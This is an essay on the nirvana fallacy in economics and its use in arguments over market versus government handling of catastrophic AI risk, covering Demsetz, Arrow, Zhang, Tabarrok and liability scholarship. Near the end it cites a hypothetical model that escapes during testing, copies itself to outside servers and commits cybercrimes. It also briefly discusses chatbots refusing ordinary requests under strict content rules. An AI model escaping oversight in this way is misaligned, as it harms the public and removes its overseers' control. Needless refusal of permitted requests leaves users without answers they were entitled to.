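# The nirvana fallacy charge in arguments over market and government handling of AI risk

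## Demsetz's distinction between ideal and real institutions

The nirvana fallacy is the mistake of judging a real institution against an unattainable ideal and concluding, from the shortfall alone, that something else should replace it. The economist Harold Demsetz described it in a 1969 article on how societies pay for invention, and called it the "nirvana approach". Critics of AI regulation now make this charge against people who want governments to address the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that listing what AI companies get wrong proves little until someone has also examined what officials would get wrong in their place. Supporters of government action reply that the market's failure would be worse than the government's, because a developer could not pay for the worst accidents, insurers would not cover them and nobody could undo them.

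Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause or enable mass death, loss of human control or damage on a national scale. Existential risk is the extreme case. The dispute over this risk is mostly about who should restrain frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Market handling relies on liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused), insurance, firms' concern for their reputations and rules that developers write for themselves. Government handling relies on licences to train or release a model, mandatory tests, bans and treaties between states. The distinction is rough, since liability depends on courts and legislatures. Liability still counts as market handling because the developer decides for itself how careful to be, and pays afterwards if it judged badly.

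A market failure occurs when people's private incentives lead to a worse outcome than one they could reach. A common cause is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision; Friedman, in *The Swedes Get It Right*, gives the example of pollution. A government failure occurs when state action, given how officials and voters behave, makes matters worse or its costs outweigh its benefits. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, retells an example from a 1988 textbook by Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate who often favours intervention. Most of the benefit of federal rice subsidies in the United States went to rich farmers. A fixed payment to each farmer would have been more efficient, but it would have shown the public who was getting the money, which Stiglitz took to be the political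 obstacle.

Much of the theory of government failure comes from public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials and voters respond to incentives as firms and consumers do. Government failure gets less attention in the classroom than market failure. Farmer Hayek's blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reports that 23 popular introductory textbooks averaged more than five mentions of market failure for each mention of government failure.

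### Arrow's argument about invention

Demsetz aimed his article at the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that perfect competition does not lead an economy to put the right amount of effort into producing new knowledge, because research is risky, an inventor can keep only part of what an invention is worth, and knowledge costs very little to share once it exists.

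To show the effects of risk, Arrow first described an economy in which it would do no damage. A farmer sowing wheat does not know how much the field will yield, because that depends on the rain. Suppose the farmer could sell contracts in advance, some promising wheat only if the rain is good and others only if it is bad. Arrow called wheat promised on such a condition a "commodity-option". If a market existed for every such contract, the farmer's revenue would be settled before the season began, and the risk would pass to whoever was most willing to carry it. Competition would then work as well under uncertainty as it does in the textbook case without it. Arrow wrote that real economies do not have these markets. They have substitutes, such as insurance and company shares, which shift only some of the risk.

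The substitutes fall short partly because of moral hazard, which insurers of the time called the "moral factor". People tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A fire policy worth more than the building would give the owner a motive for arson, and even a modest policy weakens the motive to prevent fires. Insurers can preserve some of that motive by making the customer bear part of each loss, but the customer is then less protected. The problem is especially bad in research, because a policy that paid out whenever a project failed would remove much of the reason to make it succeed, and the insurer would struggle to tell bad luck from bad decisions. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

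The remaining problem is that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. They can also copy it and undercut the seller. Patents help only in part. If someone discovers that a metal resists high heat, everyone who uses that property ought to pay, and so should any inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals. No patent office could track everyone who owes payment. When a patent does work, it puts a price on knowledge that would cost almost nothing to share, so too few people use it.

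Arrow also compared what an inventor can earn with what society could gain. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $8. The inventor licenses it to a competitive industry for $2 a unit, so the price stays at $10, buyers take 100 units and the inventor collects $200. If the product sold at its new cost of $8, buyers might take 120 units, and with a straight-line demand curve they would gain $220. Arrow called this larger sum the potential social benefit and showed that it always exceeds the inventor's reward. But at a price of $8 the inventor receives no royalty, so Arrow's ideal assumes that the invention already exists and that someone other than its users has paid for it.

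Kenneth Arrow concluded that free enterprise would underinvest in invention and research "as compared with an ideal", and most of all in basic research. He wrote that reaching the optimum would require funding from the state, or from another body that does not decide by profit and loss. This already happened to a degree, since universities, governments and private individuals carried out most basic research.

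### Demsetz's reply

In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) objected to the way Arrow inferred inefficiency from people's dislike of risk and the carelessness that insurance encourages, though he did not deny those facts. An economist who takes the nirvana approach compares an existing arrangement with an ideal norm and concludes from the gap that the arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz preferred the "comparative institution approach", now better known as comparative institutional analysis, which compares arrangements that could really exist, each with its own costs and faults, and chooses the least bad. Ronald Coase had argued similarly in his 1960 article on social cost, which dropped the assumption that bargaining is free and, as *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* summarises it, called for comparative, realistic and patient analysis of the alternatives.

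Demsetz named three errors that the nirvana approach is prone to, and found all of them in Arrow's work. One is the belief that the grass is always greener on the other side, which leads the analyst to find fault with the market and give the job to the government without examining the government. Whether public finance would do better, Demsetz wrote, "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute compares this error to a figure-skating judge who watches one contestant and then awards the prize to the other without watching the second performance.

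That account is a little unfair to Arrow, because his last two pages do discuss the government. He asked how officials would decide how much to spend on research, and thought the most they could probably do was estimate future returns from past ones. He asked how they would keep contractors efficient while paying their costs plus a fixed fee, and admitted that such contracts lead to abuses. He also reported the view of Charles Hitch, a RAND colleague, that governments lean against risky inventions and centralise too much. Demsetz acknowledged these paragraphs but complained that they did not lead Arrow to reconsider his earlier charge that the market was inefficient. Arrow's defenders can point out that in his famous sentence he described what an optimum would require and did not promise that a government would deliver one, but he still judged the market before he examined the government.

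The fallacy of the free lunch concerns the missing markets. Demsetz wrote that if running a market in commodity-options costs more than people gain by shifting their risks, nobody will or should set one up. An economist who calls the result "non-optimal" is treating the missing market as if it were free. Demsetz (1964) had already counted markets, government bureaus and policing devices among the scarce goods that somebody has to pay for. In another 1969 paper, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020) reproduces, he gave the general rule that an economy without any imperfections is efficient only if removing them costs nothing.

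A reader can easily mistake this argument for a proof that whatever exists is efficient. Demsetz wrote "let me suppose" before saying that the missing markets would cost more than they would yield. The Fraser Institute drops the supposition and calls the absence of many commodity-options "a market success". To justify that conclusion, someone would have to compare the costs with the gains and check whether another arrangement could shift the same risks more cheaply. An economist cannot tell from a market's absence alone whether it is missing for the reason Demsetz gave, because the law forbids it, or because the people who would benefit cannot organise to pay for it.

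The last error is the belief that people could be different. Arrow expected markets to invest too little in research, partly because people are averse to risk. Demsetz answered that this aversion is a preference like any other, and that a definition of efficiency has to take it into account. An economy that takes fewer risks than it would if nobody minded them may be giving people what they want. Moving the decision to the state would not remove the aversion, since government employees share it and politicians also fear losing office. Demsetz's example was the post office. A better postal service seemed technically possible and economically promising, but politicians held back because improvements might put postal workers out of a job.

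He treated moral hazard the same way. Insured people take less care, and Demsetz counted this as one of the costs of providing insurance, no different in kind from the cost an employer bears when unwatched workers shirk. He compared it to mining, where companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient because it is not "complete". Insurers likewise leave some risks uncovered because carelessness would make the cover too expensive, and then it may be cheapest for people to bear those risks themselves. Arguing that the problem would vanish if customers took as much care with a policy as without one assumes different customers from the ones insurers have. Arrow and Demsetz were both thinking mainly of inventors and investors who stand to lose their own money, so it is a separate question whether the comparison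 holds for AI accidents that injure strangers.

### What the charge leaves open

Demsetz did not object to ideals as such, though people who repeat the charge often forget this. In the passage that introduces the nirvana approach, quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he says that a comparative analyst may use an ideal norm as a standard, but must then measure every practical alternative against it and pick the one that seems likely to come closest. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) quotes the same passage but stops just before the clause that allows an ideal norm, then deplores economists who condemn markets for falling short of "imagined ideals". Someone who knows only the shorter version could think that mentioning an ideal at all is a fallacy.

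The full version is easy to apply to AI. Someone may reasonably point out that frontier developers, left alone, fall short of an ideal world in which no AI system ever causes a mass-casualty accident. They commit the fallacy if they then propose handing oversight to a licensing agency without asking how far the agency would fall short too. Suppose that in some period developers on their own would let through ten serious accidents and the agency seven, and that the agency's other costs are smaller than the harm from the three accidents it prevents. Under Demsetz's method, the agency is the better choice even though neither option reaches zero, and the developers would be the better choice if the numbers were reversed.

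Demsetz also criticised Arrow's inference without ruling out its conclusion. On moral hazard, he asked whether some other arrangement might economise better than private insurance, and answered, "There may well be such an arrangement". He objected that Arrow had not demonstrated this, so the allegation of inefficiency "may well be wrong and certainly is premature". A successful nirvana fallacy charge therefore shows that an opponent has not yet supported a conclusion. Showing that the conclusion is false requires the same comparison the opponent left out. On The Conversable Economist's reading, Demsetz's argument does not imply that every policy will fail, and a textbook case of market failure is a reasonable place to start discussing real institutions.

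The Fraser Institute stretches the charge further when it accuses a public finance textbook by Harvey Rosen and Ted Gayer of the nirvana approach. Rosen and Gayer explain that no company sells insurance against becoming poor because a customer might stop working hard and the insurer could not tell idleness from bad luck. The quoted passage describes a missing market but proposes nothing to replace it, so it does not contain the inference that Demsetz attacked. The charge fits the economist Mark Thoma better, whom the same Fraser Institute chapter also quotes. Thoma held that a market needs perfectly informed participants, and he wanted the government to ensure that there is no fraud, without saying how. He did concede that officials can do little about the quality of wine or art.

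Demsetz accepted that some policies could credibly promise to improve on the existing state of affairs. Near the end of the 1969 article, in a passage that Farmer Hayek reproduces, he gives the example of abolishing monopolies that the law protects. He found this proposal credible because governments can abolish such monopolies and economists know fairly well how the resulting competition will work. He contrasts it with a proposal to take moral hazard and similar problems away from the market. Carelessness, dislike of risk and the cost of negotiating would remain, and the proposal's supporters could not "yet" claim to predict how the government bodies would behave. Farmer Hayek infers that government remedies for market inefficiency are much less likely to raise welfare than the abolition of legal monopolies. Demsetz made the narrower claim that supporters of such remedies lacked a tested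 account of how governments act in 1969. Evidence about real governments could supply one, and it could favour either side.

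## The charge against those who want the state to act

In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), Jiawei Zhang examined proposals to govern AI for the three errors that Demsetz found in Arrow's work. Zhang is a legal researcher at Berkeley and the Technical University of Munich. He circulated the paper in January 2025, and *The Regulatory Review* published it that October.

### Demsetz's three errors in AI policy

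People who distrust machines often ask for human oversight, meaning that a person must check or approve what an AI system does. Zhang objects that a machine's mistakes do not show that a person would make fewer, and he treats the assumption that a person would as a case of believing the grass is greener on the other side. He blames this partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a worse human decision to a better one from an algorithm. Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe, whom he cites, attribute the aversion to several causes, including a desire to stay in control and a tendency to forgive errors by people much more readily than errors by machines.

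Zhang's evidence that human involvement can go wrong comes from the training of chatbots. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer, so their opinions influence it. Google trained its chatbot Gemini to be more accurate and inclusive, and as a result it produced images of a black George Washington and a woman as pope. The example shows that human intervention can backfire, but not how often it does or how Gemini would have performed without it, so Zhang has not made the comparison that he asks of others. Google was also adjusting its own product, which is quite different from a law that requires a person to supervise a machine's decisions.

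Zhang finds the same error among people who see that AI companies pursue profit and conclude that a government would control the risks better. His examples of government control are licences that developers must obtain in advance, audits, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision. He argues that supporters of these schemes must explain why officials would do better than the companies, since officials may lack technical expertise, gather information badly and react too slowly. He also believes that market pressure already makes companies reduce their systems' risks, a claim that needs the same scrutiny. He names no particular licensing proposal here, so readers cannot check whether supporters of licensing left out the comparison.

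Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy comes from China. Article 4 of the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI lists the kinds of illegal content that providers must avoid. Zhang reads the article as a zero-risk standard that no provider could meet. He predicts that providers will protect themselves by making their chatbots refuse requests, turning ChatGPT into what he calls "Sorry"GPT, and that users will lose answers they wanted. He gives no figures for refusals, so it is unclear how much users would lose. He also writes that the policymakers did not realise what their standard would do, but they may have realised it and decided that control over content mattered more. That would not be a free lunch fallacy, though someone who values free access to information could still call it a terrible decision.

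Zhang sees the belief that people could be different in proposals for a legal duty of truthfulness. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell discuss such a duty as a remedy for the "careless speech" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Zhang objects that the duty holds models to the standard of a world in which nobody speaks carelessly, although models learn from what people write and repeat their mistakes. He makes a similar complaint about rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, arguing that the human brain is also a black box, that people make their reasons sound better than they are, and that nobody requires them to explain their decisions fully.

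The truthfulness example stretches Demsetz's idea. Demsetz was writing about human traits, such as dislike of risk, that would remain if the state took over the task. A language model is a product that its maker can change at some cost. A duty of truthfulness might cost too much or demand the impossible, but one can want a more accurate product without imagining that people are different. The charge fits explainability better. If a rule keeps a machine out of a job because nobody can explain its decisions, and the decisions of the human who does the job instead are just as hard to explain, the rule may have no benefit.

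Zhang recommends comparing a world with AI to the real world, which already contains bias, misinformation and opaque decisions, and asking how AI makes those risks worse. This comparison works for long-standing harms but gives less guidance about a loss of human control over AI, which has no familiar human version to use as a baseline. None of his examples concerns a catastrophe. Zhang says he has exposed fundamental flaws in how people approach AI governance, but adds that he is criticising their reasoning and does not challenge the conclusion of any specific proposal.

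### Tabarrok's argument about existential risk

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, applied similar reasoning to the possibility that AI could end humanity. Maxwell Tabarrok writes the blog Maximum Progress, and he also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take that possibility seriously. He considers both misuse, in which people employ AI as a tool to do harm, and misalignment, in which AI systems act on their own against human interests. He does not mention Demsetz, but his inference has the same structure:

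1. The private incentives of AI companies are far from perfect. Their work creates large externalities, and competition may push them to move too fast.
2. Bad private incentives justify government involvement only if there is reason to believe that governments can reliably improve them.
3. Governments have incentives of their own. These favour results before the next election, military strength against rivals, and benefits for small, well-organised groups.
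4. Most of the cost of an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office, so governments will tend to ignore it.
5. Campaigners sometimes win good laws in spite of these incentives, but governments can turn the laws to other ends later.
6. Therefore, showing that private incentives are bad does not show that governments would improve them.

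This conclusion is hard to dispute, and it needs little more than the demand for a reason to trust governments. Tabarrok also makes a much stronger claim, that government involvement would probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse. The material about elections, armies and lobbies supports that claim, and he relies on the history of nuclear technology and American environmental law as well. A reader could accept the modest conclusion and still think the stronger one unproven.

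Tabarrok's premise about borders and elections is weaker than it looks. Even if most of the harm from extinction would fall on foreigners and future generations, every voter and official in the country would die too. Seth Herd, commenting under Tabarrok's post, pointed out that very few people in government understood the argument about extinction, so nobody had yet seen how officials would respond to it. Those who did understand it might change their minds for the sake of their own children. The premise is more plausible for a disaster that officials expect long after they leave office.

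On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the essay draws conclusions about what campaigns for specific rules would achieve from how governments behave by default. Tabarrok replied that he had also argued that specific campaigns can backfire, because fear of AI motivates most of them and politicians can use that fear to support other policies. His example was a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence may be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

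### Replies from people who want regulation

The highest-scoring comment under Tabarrok's post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI. He complained that Tabarrok had not engaged with the case that advocates of regulation make. He said they know that regulation often stifles progress or ends in regulatory capture, where regulated companies come to steer their regulator. They want it anyway because they think that worlds without regulation of AGI are "even more doomed". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) Advocates who argue this way avoid the nirvana fallacy because they are choosing between two bad options, and a critic has to show that they chose the wrong one.

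Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the charge might apply to people who want the state to act. He distrusted any argument that a terrible policy is worth trying because the alternative is worse. He borrowed a warning from another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, that people who believe everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are mistaken, in which case drastic measures could do real damage. Ngo feared that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people could lead to totalitarianism. He also feared that such rules could put governments in charge of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that governments might be worse at it than companies.

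Kokotajlo answered that he had said regulation often goes badly, which is milder than calling it terrible. He added that Ngo's rule would also count against surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. By that analogy, an advocate of regulation has to show that the outlook without it is bad enough to justify the risk, and that there is some reason to think the government will help. People disagree about the first point, with some putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and others above 80%. On the second, no government has ever controlled the development of AGI, so the evidence has to come from other industries.

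Another commenter under Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett, estimated how much a pause would have to reduce the risk to be justified. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If AGI would end such deaths, about 0.7% of the people now alive would die during a one-year pause, so the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for people who care mainly about present humans. He guessed that a year's pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by ten points or more. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he found a gain of that size hard to believe. He also doubted the explanations he had heard of how a pause would help.

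Both of them were evaluating a pause that works as intended, but a comparison of real institutions has to include the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a successful pause would cut the risk by ten percentage points, a botched one would achieve nothing, and both would delay AGI by a year. If governments succeed one time in ten, the expected reduction in risk is one point, and the pause is still worthwhile by Barnett's measure. If they succeed one time in twenty, the expected reduction is half a point, and the pause does more harm than good. If a botched pause raised the risk, governments would have to succeed more often for a pause to be worthwhile.

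Ngo also complained that he had seen hardly any writing on how regulatory capture could increase existential risk. A commenter named Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the AI policy people he spoke to regularly had considered how regulation could do net harm. Kokotajlo remembered raising capture with Ngo many times, and even calling it the most likely outcome. Ngo explained that he meant papers, blog posts or talks. He had a point, since outsiders cannot check a comparison that advocates make only in private. Some written accounts do exist. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a collection of very short stories about rules that make things worse, some of them deliberately incompatible with each other. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, concedes that regulating AI effectively will be unusually difficult even compared with earlier emerging technologies, before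 considering the libertarian Adam Thierer's case for leaving the matter to the market. But neither the stories nor this general admission gives the probability of capture, which the comparison depends on.

A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who thinks governments are too short-sighted to handle existential risk would entrust it to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms take better account of the future because an asset's price reflects its future earnings. A retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since a ruined farm would sell for less, but a politician leaving office has no such asset to sell. The farmer's incentive protects his own land, though, while an AI accident could hurt people who own no part of the developer. Tabarrok acknowledged that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and asked again whether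 governments can be relied on to improve them. His critic answered that democracy would be pointless if elected representatives followed only their own interests.

The commenter quetzal_rainbow pointed out that leaving companies alone would not stop governments from working on AI themselves. Tabarrok emphasizes the danger of military AI, but if armies will build dangerous systems whether or not the state regulates private developers, that danger counts against regulation only to the extent that regulation makes it worse. Tabarrok claims that it would, because governments would restrict civilian uses while exempting their own, but the size of that effect is a separate question from how dangerous military AI is.

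### Comparison in the free-market literature

*Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper by James Broughel for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives a procedure for making the comparison, drawn from rules that American agencies are already supposed to follow. The agency shows that a problem exists, defines the outcome it wants, lists alternative solutions and ranks them. Broughel says regulators commonly make the mistake of analysing only the option they have already chosen. For self-driving cars he lists nine options, including no action, a standards body run by the industry, mandatory tests before release, liability laws and a federal database of accidents. An agency that compared only different versions of the mandatory test would miss most of these options.

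Existential risk is hard to handle with this procedure, because even a small chance of saving humanity seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Broughel therefore suggests weighing risks against risks. A pause meant to reduce existential risk might instead raise it, by holding back well-meaning companies and giving the lead to rogue states or terrorists. But he accepts strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he thinks it would be reasonable to legally limit access to AI software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens.

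Broughel is less convincing when he tries to establish a default. He compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and the wealth they create, across eight scenarios. He favors resilience in four and prevention in none, and concludes that resilience should be the default. But in those four, AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or no policy can achieve the desired outcome. In every scenario where the danger is real and a policy could reduce it, his table allows either approach, even when the risk is existential and the policy is cheap. The tally reflects how he divided up the cases, and he does not estimate how likely each one is.

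In *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Alden Abbott opposes comprehensive federal regulation "at this time" because AI is already subject to general criminal and civil law. He cites a Justice Department investigation into the use of software to fix apartment rents. An advocate who compares a new agency with a world in which developers face no law therefore exaggerates what the agency would add. But price-fixing is a much smaller harm than catastrophe, and a separate argument is needed to show that the same laws would restrain a developer whose model might cause mass death.

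### When the charge sticks

The nirvana fallacy charge is justified when an argument infers a role for the state from the faults of the market alone. To avoid it, a proposer has to say which body would act, what powers it would have and how it would probably fail, and then give a reason to think it would still do less badly than the existing arrangements. That reason might be wrong, but a critic would need evidence about how such bodies behave to show this, and could not rely on the charge of fallacy alone.

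Short quotations make the charge look easier to prove than it is. Econlib's *Is AI Dumber Than a Cat?* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, as saying that competition and the profit motive alone should not protect the public, and "That is why I think we need governments involved." The writer calls this an error. Bengio's two sentences alone do not compare markets with government, but a remark to a journalist is rarely someone's whole case. The writer's own comparison is also very general, describing government as a simple and blunt organisation and free competition as complex and productive without discussing a particular agency or danger.

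Senator Chuck Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework, from June 2023, fails the test. As Broughel describes it, the framework lists five objectives (security, accountability, foundations, explain and innovation) but gives few concrete policy details. Because it doesn't name a body or its powers, nobody can estimate how the government would fail or compare those failures with the companies'. If Schumer meant the framework as an agenda for drafting a law, it is unfinished and involves no fallacy. But someone who cites it as a reason to prefer the state to the market cannot answer the charge.

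Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license AI. Broughel ranks this among the most specific plans of its time, and because it sets out who would regulate AI and how, he can predict what would go wrong. He expects large companies to capture the licensing process and open-source developers to suffer. He would demand a clear path to success, flexibility for small firms and an easy means of repeal, such as an expiry date that legislators could extend only on strong evidence. He wrote that nobody had offered a plan like that.

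Kokotajlo's suggestions under Tabarrok's post pass the test, though only in outline. At a minimum, he wanted developers to report publicly what their internal systems can do, and to publish a justification for their claims about those systems' goals and limits. At the maximum, he wanted all AGI research to take place in a single United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries could watch the work, bring their own experts to argue about its safety and vote on each major training run. He wrote that some alternatives to a simple pause are more complicated and "easily corrupted", and he thought rules based on testing and mitigation could end in a selective pause that spares the largest companies, but he believed an unregulated race would be worse. His critics can still ask what would happen if a major power refused to join, or if the countries voting on a training run wanted the resulting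 model for their armies. These are objections to his judgement of how the institutions would perform, and the nirvana fallacy charge does not settle them.

Some proposals divide the work between the state and the market, so each part needs to be examined separately. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2026), proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from government-licensed private regulators. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would develop technical methods of meeting them. The paper presents this as a way around the limits of both direct state rules and excessive delegation to industry. A comparison of this proposal with those alternatives would have to consider whether companies would shop for the most lenient regulator, and whether licensing officials could detect it.

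A plan can pass the test without being flawless, since Demsetz asked only for the least bad arrangement available. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib 2025) describes writers who believe that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and who support targeted regulation in principle, but often oppose targeted legislation when it appears. Salib finds this puzzling, although he is sceptical of AI regulation in general. If these writers reject a bill only because they can imagine a better one, they are taking the nirvana approach to legislation. They could defend themselves by showing that the bill would do more harm than no new law, or that a better bill has a realistic chance of passing.

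## The charge turned against defenders of the market

Demsetz's rule applies equally to people who prefer the market. A critic of regulation can list the ways agencies fail, such as capture, ignorance and delay, and conclude that courts, insurers and firms' concern for their reputations should handle AI risk instead. If the critic assumes that these work as well in practice as in theory, the critic makes the mistake Demsetz found in Arrow, but in favor of the market.

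Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes this reversed charge in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He complains that some libertarians presume any intervention to be worse than the problem it addresses and expect profit-seeking firms to protect competition, privacy and civil liberties, but he doesn't name a libertarian who holds this view. He also comes close to the original error when he says the market will not correct AI's problems and asks for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, without considering who would enforce them or how the enforcers might fail.

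*The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole 2013) recounts a clearer example from legal scholarship. Richard Epstein wanted courts to compensate many more landowners for regulations that reduce the value of their property. Neil Komesar replied that Epstein had not accounted for the limits of the courts. Judges could resolve only a small fraction of the claims Epstein's rule would create, and a judiciary large enough to resolve them all would be a very different institution. Komesar concluded that most property owners might be better off living with the legislature's mistakes.

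Cole accuses Demsetz of the same error. In a 1967 article on property rights, Demsetz asked why societies tend to move from common property to private property. He described how hard it would be for a community to agree on limits to the use of a common resource, assuming that every member had to consent and anyone could hold out. He concluded that private ownership was preferable, but he did not estimate what it would cost to divide the resource into private holdings. Cole calls the article a perfect example of the nirvana approach, though he allows that Demsetz may have been right about private ownership. The equivalent mistake about AI would be to count every cost of creating and running a licensing agency while treating liability as free.

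### The conditions for efficient liability

In theory, a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take the efficient amount of care, the point at which a little more care would cost as much as the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test saves $5 million in expected damages, so a developer that would have to pay those damages runs it. A second test also costs $1 million but lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, which saves $500,000, so the developer skips it.

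*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the assumptions behind proofs of this kind. The proofs assume that everyone is perfectly rational, self-interested and perfectly informed, and that there are no market failures. They also assume that people have solved their collective action problems, in which each person acts sensibly but the group does badly, and that the courts impose liability as the law intends. Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a reason to look for faults that insurers could correct, but he took these assumptions from the standard economics of accident law.

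Frontier developers know about the danger in general. Trout cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". But to choose the right amount of care, a developer also has to know how much each precaution would reduce the risk. Trout describes AI catastrophes as very uncertain future risks, so nobody can look up the percentages assumed in the example above.

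The assumption of rationality is doubtful too. People often round very small probabilities down to zero, and optimists accept the average figure for a risk but believe their own is lower. Trout reports that researchers have found these biases in company managers as well as consumers. Older firms handle rare disasters better if their industry has already had some, but frontier AI is a young industry. Managers also tend to hold a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, which weakens Tabarrok's argument that firms look further ahead than politicians. A share price may reflect profits decades away, but the manager who decides whether to delay a model may have left long before a rare accident happens.

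Real courts also differ from the ones in the proofs. Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the vast majority of tort cases (lawsuits over harm) are dismissed or settled. Because very few go to trial, courts establish the facts of few accidents and set few precedents. A company that settles still pays, and that prospect can make it careful. The lack of precedents is probably the bigger problem for AI, because a developer cannot find out what precautions a court would expect against a kind of accident that no court has considered. Trout adds that when AI agents from different companies cause harm together, victims would struggle to show which developer was responsible. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the first test in the example would save the developer only $500,000 in expected damages, and the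 developer would skip that test too.

Courts can also err in the other direction. Ball says that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had caused a panic among American insurers. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance, and some could not get it at all.

Even a perfect court cannot collect more than a company owns, and a company may also expect the government to rescue it. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Someone who compares regulation with a market in which developers bear the full cost of a catastrophe is therefore comparing it with an ideal market, because a bailout is likely in the real one.

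A collective action problem weakens the incentive to protect reputation. Trout expects that an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that pays to prevent such an accident protects its rivals as well as itself, so it has too little reason to pay. Rivals can also use the results of safety research without sharing the cost, a problem Arrow described in the case of inventions. Competition for market share makes each developer even less willing to spend on distant risks.

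Insurers could correct some of these faults, because they can charge a company more for taking risks before any accident happens. Their record is mixed. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, but other insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or have encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but only if the government first required developers to buy carefully designed cover against catastrophes. Anyone who relies on his argument therefore has to examine the legislators who would write that requirement as well as the insurers.

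These problems do not make liability useless, and rejecting it because it falls short of the textbook model would be another nirvana fallacy. But its advocates cannot use the proofs to show that it would control AI risk well. They have to estimate how much care real courts would induce.

### Market pressure and harms that customers never see

In the article discussed earlier, Zhang wrote that AI companies "under sufficient market forces" will keep derisking their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". In support, he cites a book by Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, though its subtitle, *How Free Market Mythology Transformed Us from Citizen Kings to Market Servants*, suggests that they have doubts about markets. He also cites his own article, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), where he argues that competition among information sources reduces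 many of the risks from what chatbots say.

That mechanism makes sense for wrong answers, because a user can check a doubtful claim elsewhere and a chatbot that is often wrong may lose users. It doesn't work for a chatbot that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, because the user gets what he wants and the victims are not customers. Zhang's 2024 article also allows for regulation of privacy violations, copyright infringement and other risks that the information market may not handle well. Catastrophic risk seems to belong in that group, so the article does not support his broader statement about derisking.

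The word "sufficient" also makes the statement hard to test. If a company leaves a danger in place, Zhang can always say that the market forces were too weak. He would need to measure their strength independently of how safe the systems turned out to be. His claim that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement is more modest and more plausible.

Trout makes the same distinction in terms of who gets hurt. Buyers have a reason to pay more for a safer product when an unsafe one could injure them, so market pressure can partly replace liability, though it works less well when buyers cannot judge how safe the product is. They have much less reason to care about accidents that injure strangers. Chatbots often present invented claims as fact, and developers work hard to reduce this because unreliable models are hard to sell to banks and other demanding customers. Trout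 contrasts this with a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Nobody has bought that model yet, so its developer faces no pressure from dissatisfied buyers. The two kinds of harm can overlap. A coding agent that introduces a bug into a widely used platform hurts both its buyer and the public, so fixing the problem for the buyer also protects everyone else.

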